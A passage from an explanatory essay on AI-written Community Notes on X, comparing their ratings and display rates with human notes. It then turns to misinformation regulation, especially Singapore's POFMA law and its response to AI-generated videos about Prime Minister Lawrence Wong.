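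Raters scored the AI notes higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.10 among both neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Li and Bakker describe this as approval across the political spectrum, which is true of the averages but generous, since the bridging algorithm requires support from both sides. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one tweet, the ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons.

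Yet X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Timing explains at least part of the gap. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, whereas people could write as soon as they saw it. On tweets with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes. The typical AI note therefore collected 22 ratings and the typical human note 51, and the algorithm holds back notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a tweet, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Slightly more of them would also have passed the threshold, but that difference could be due to chance.

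The AI writer had two weaknesses. Raters who criticised its notes were more likely than those who criticised human notes to say that the post needed no note (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. It also had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content. It did much better on health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources already exist. A newly generated image has no such source, and the system had no tools for reverse image search or reading watermarks.

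*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a larger study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of posts. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything, and 17.6% of the human notes were on posts that the note writers considered not misleading. In Li and Bakker's test, where human and AI notes concerned the same set of posts, X displayed 18.02% of the human notes, about the same share as for AI notes in the R Street study.

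The think tank also found that AI writers alleged manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for people, and attributes the difference to AI's natural talent for detecting synthetic images. The figures can't show this because they measure how often writers made the allegation, not how often they were right, and the field test found no such talent.

AI writers started late, but by mid-2026 they wrote about half of the notes that X displayed. X's team now runs its own AI writer, the Community Writer, which uses versions of the Grok model. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. When both it and another writer had proposed a note on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. AI writers also covered posts that people had not.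 Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note from a human writer and 30% had none from an AI. These figures come from X's own staff, but an outside count of the AI share is close to theirs. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

### What still depends on people

ModBench found that models write seriously flawed notes, which is no longer true of the best systems. Its conclusion that moderation needs trustworthy human-written information still holds, because AI writers get their evidence from people. The outlets they cite most include Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes, according to R Street Institute. Human notes could also be used to train software that suggests sources for new claims, as Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) propose in *CommunityFact*,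 another paper from Jaidka's group.

People can also improve an AI draft. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. The revisions generally made notes more helpful, especially when a contributor had challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few contributors rated them.

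It is less clear whether the contributors' judgement is good enough. The field studies measure whether raters liked the AI notes, not whether the notes were true. Wu and colleagues found that people who rate health notes often mistake fluent writing for accuracy, and fluency is what language models are best at. X also trains its AI writer on what contributors have found helpful, which could reinforce the mistake. Li and Bakker's data offer some reassurance, since the AI notes cited somewhat more credible sources than the human ones and critics called them incorrect about as often. Still, an expert would have to check a sample of displayed AI notes to settle the question, as the medical professionals did for the human notes on COVID-19.

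Such checks matter more now that a few systems write half the notes. A flaw in the Community Writer could affect thousands of posts, while a volunteer's misunderstanding affects a handful. The sources that notes cite also matter more. Borenstein and colleagues warn that Meta's withdrawal threatens the finances of fact-checking organisations. If those organisations publish less, AI writers will have less to cite, particularly on conspiracy theories, where both human and AI writers now depend on published research.

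## What Jaidka and her co-authors ask of platforms and regulators

Platforms adopted most of the measures described so far voluntarily, and they can drop them, as Meta dropped its American fact-checkers. Governments can make some of these measures compulsory. In their policy paper, Jaidka and colleagues list four things that lawmakers should consider.

Jaidka and her co-authors say the rules have to keep changing with the technology. Their aims and tools have to be clear, because "regulation" can mean anything from binding rules to supervised self-regulation, and governments can also use education. Lawmakers must decide whether the rules apply to content, to the people who create it, to those who share it or to platforms. The rules should reduce harm without stifling innovation or driving it abroad.

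Few people would object to any of these four, but they are hard to combine. A law that names particular tools is clear but dates quickly. Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), passed in 2019, targets false statements of fact however people make them, so it also covers deepfakes, as the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2026), has confirmed. But such a broad law leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever applies it.

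### Whether to regulate the generators

Jaidka and her co-authors leave open whether governments should regulate the tools that generate content, but their examples mostly suggest that they should not. They note that writing a hateful lie in a diary is not a crime, and that nobody punishes word-processing software for the threats people type on it. As an exception, they mention that many countries ban creating or possessing sexual images of children, including synthetic images that nobody shares.

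The comparison to a diary is a good one. If the man in the reservoir example generates his images of dead fish and never posts them, he misleads nobody. The word processor is a worse comparison, because it only records what he types, while a generator writes thirty captions in four languages, some of which he may not speak. The company that runs the generator also processes every request, so it can refuse some and watermark the results, whereas a word processor's maker would have to start reading its customers' documents to do the same.

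But the request doesn't reveal what the man will do with the picture, which could also illustrate a novel. This also makes the exception hard to extend to political fakes, since a fake video of a politician may be satire, whereas no use makes sexual images of children acceptable. Companies also cannot control models that people have downloaded. The case for modest duties such as watermarking is therefore stronger than the case for making companies liable for every falsehood. Jaidka and her co-authors point out that the watermarks American companies promised in 2023 were only for images and video, so the man's captions would carry none.

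### Laws on harmful but legal content

Most of the laws that Jaidka and her co-authors compare do not deal well with content that is harmful but legal. In their 2024 account, they describe the laws but do not measure which ones reduce misinformation.

Suppose that the reservoir post breaks no criminal law. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects X from liability for it. The protection covers content that someone else provides, so it may not extend to text that a platform's own model generates. The European Union's Digital Services Act does not define disinformation, and it limits measures against harmful but legal content to very large platforms and search engines. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, says it is not responsible for removing content but will help ensure that companies have effective systems to prevent harm.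 Neither the European nor the British law would have a regulator order X to delete this post.

Australia's 2023 draft bill would have given the media regulator more power to question platforms about their efforts against misinformation. The government postponed it after objections about free speech and abandoned it in November 2024. China goes much further than any of these and often blocks harmless material. Its censors briefly blocked Winnie the Pooh because of memes comparing him to President Xi Jinping, and their attempt to suppress discussion of the "Jasmine Revolution" in 2011 affected online sales of jasmine tea. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

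Simon Chesterman, a law professor and one of the co-authors, has since written in *Why policing truth is no longer enough* (2026) that as fact-checks and AI labels reach their limits, governments are paying more attention to the systems that make harmful information spread. The European and British laws already tend to focus on these systems, while POFMA mostly deals with individual statements.

### How a POFMA order works

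*Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act*, a guide from Singapore's Ministry of Law, describes two conditions for an order under the Act. There must be a false statement of fact, not an opinion, and acting against it must be in the public interest, which includes protecting public health, elections and confidence in public institutions. A minister decides whether both conditions are met and must explain why the statement is false.

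If the reservoir were in Singapore, the minister could have the POFMA Office send the man a Correction Direction. He would have to post a notice that his claim is false, a link to the facts, or both, but he could leave the original post as it was. Mei, who forwarded the picture in good faith, would not have committed an offence. If the man ignored the order, the minister could send the platform a Targeted Correction Direction, requiring it to show a correction to every user who saw the falsehood there.

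That happened to the comedian Sammy Obeid in a case that did not involve AI. He received an order on 1 September 2025 over posts about how a state agency had handled his script. Three days later, MDDI announced in *Minister for Digital Development and Information Instructs POFMA Office* (2025) that he had not complied and that Meta and X would receive targeted orders.

Corrections are by far the most common measure. The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 146 Correction Directions, 39 targeted ones and 5 general ones, which reach all users or readers of a service in Singapore. The government had never used its powers to make someone stop communicating a falsehood or to make a platform disable one, but it had issued eight orders to block or disable access to online locations such as websites.

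The man can ask the minister to cancel the order and then appeal to the High Court, which can hear the case as early as nine days after his request to the minister. Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* summarises the 2021 ruling in which the Court of Appeal upheld the law and set out five questions for such appeals:

1. What claim did the minister mean to correct?
2. Does the post make that claim?
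3. Is it a claim of fact?
4. Is it false?
5. Did at least one person in Singapore access it online?

The second question favours the minister. If the man had written "Look what they've done to our water" above his fish from abroad, some readers would think he meant the local reservoir and others would take it as a general complaint about pollution. The order can stand as long as one reasonable reading is false and an appreciable part of the audience in Singapore would read the post that way. The man bears the burden of proof. None of the five questions concerns the public interest, which the court left to the minister, although the man can separately seek judicial review of the minister's decision.

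Jaidka and her co-authors mention that POFMA drew criticism when Singapore adopted it, but they do not describe the criticism. An obvious objection is that ministers rule on claims about their own government. In March 2026, for example, MinLaw's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026) announced that the law minister had ordered corrections to articles and posts about the appointment of the Attorney-General. The ministry's general defence is that ministers can act faster than courts and face political consequences for bad decisions, whereas an independent body might deadlock.

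Speed matters, since notes on X that arrived after two days hardly reduced reposts. Political consequences are a weaker safeguard when the disputed claim could lose the government votes. X's bridging algorithm is slower, but no political camp can decide the outcome alone.

Orders also do little to deter a determined publisher. The March order concerned The Online Citizen, a political news site that had received 25 Correction Directions in six years, according to MDDI (2026). The government also made it publish that correction in a printed newspaper. CNA's *2 websites set up by The Online Citizen to bypass POFMA restrictions* (2026) reports that by June the ministry was acting against two more websites, which it said the publisher had set up to get around POFMA restrictions. Some people openly refuse to comply. In October 2026, the activist Kokila Annamalai contested a charge of defying a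 correction order. CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) calls this the first such trial.

### The AI videos about Lawrence Wong

In the best-documented case involving AI-generated content, the government decided not to issue an order. South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos* describes a YouTube campaign in which seven in ten videos attacked Lawrence Wong, the prime minister, often with invented stories that he was about to lose his position. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, says a 20-minute video can cost as little as US$1 to US$2.

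The government told parliament that it had not used POFMA because Singaporeans would see that the stories were made up. It had also responded through the news media, and YouTube had removed most of the videos it knew of under the platform's own rules on misinformation and spam. But MDDI (2026) conceded that similar videos and accounts had come back.

The first of these reasons is the weakest. The opposition politician Sylvia Lim later asked whether the government tests deepfakes on vulnerable groups before deciding that they are too obvious to need an order. MDDI replied that it weighs a range of factors in each case, and did not mention any such tests.

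Correction orders are poorly suited to this kind of campaign because each one has to identify a false statement and explain what is wrong with it, while the channel's owner can publish ten new stories for US$20. POFMA also contains a more suitable power, the Account Restriction Direction, which can stop fake or coordinated accounts from communicating with people in Singapore. The government had not used it by July 2026.

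Such videos may have a small audience, though. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) describes roughly 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia. They drew just over 3 million views, an average of about 6,000 each, which fits the argument that people's limited attention restricts the spread of misinformation more than its supply does.

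### Digital resilience and its burden

Jaidka and her co-authors also want a framework for digital resilience that motivates people to take responsibility for what they read and share. Their main reason is that by the time lawmakers adopt a rule, the technology it was written for may be obsolete. Checks and platform enforcement also take hours or days, while people can make and share a deepfake in minutes, as the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) points out, and Singapore's measures have little effect on deepfakes made abroad.

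Singapore's government also treats resilience as central. In July 2026, it blocked 14 posts that used real but selected images of crowds in Little India and at a religious festival to claim falsely that Indians were overrunning the country. Hamzah (2026), in *More fake, AI content entering S'pore's online space*, quotes the junior home affairs minister Goh Pei Ming, who called a discerning population "the most important defence" against such attempts to divide society.

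These posts and the videos about Wong were mainly in Chinese, which illustrates why Jaidka and her co-authors want research that applies across languages and cultures, and experiments on different demographic groups. A course that works for English-speaking students may not help a retired Mandarin speaker who gets her news from YouTube.

Jaidka and her co-authors write that responsibility has largely fallen on developers, with too little attention to how people consume information. This leaves them open to the usual objection to resilience, that it makes users deal with problems platforms create. They do not answer the objection directly, but an answer can be drawn from their paper, where they treat education as one tool among several and stress the growing role of platforms. They also plan to test recommender systems that pair similar headlines with substantially different content, and others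 that give users more control over what they see. If those systems work, platforms could take over part of the effort from users.

There is also a limit to what users can do. In August 2026, someone sent in an AI-generated photograph of a crocodile in Singapore's Pandan Reservoir. Chesterman writes that the national water agency ran it through several detection tools without a clear result, and that the authorities took precautions. Mei is unlikely to do better by examining her picture of dead fish, but she can ask who took it and whether anyone else has independently reported the same thing. Resilience courses should therefore teach people to check sources, not just warn them about fakes as the video in the Canadian experiment did.

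Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in essays for the Knight First Amendment Institute that spreading disinformation is harder than producing it, so platforms' defences matter more than AI itself. The Wong videos partly support this, since YouTube removed most of them without a POFMA order. A professor quoted in NUS Computing's *Fabricating Political Upheaval in Singapore* likewise recommends countering AI with AI, much as email providers filter spam instead of trying to prevent it. Jaidka and her co-authors similarly want to explore AI agents that find and correct false content on their own.

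But YouTube made its removals under its own rules, which it is free to relax. A law can require platforms to maintain such defences without having a minister rule on individual claims, which is roughly the European and British approach. Jaidka and her co-authors do not choose between that approach and Singapore's.
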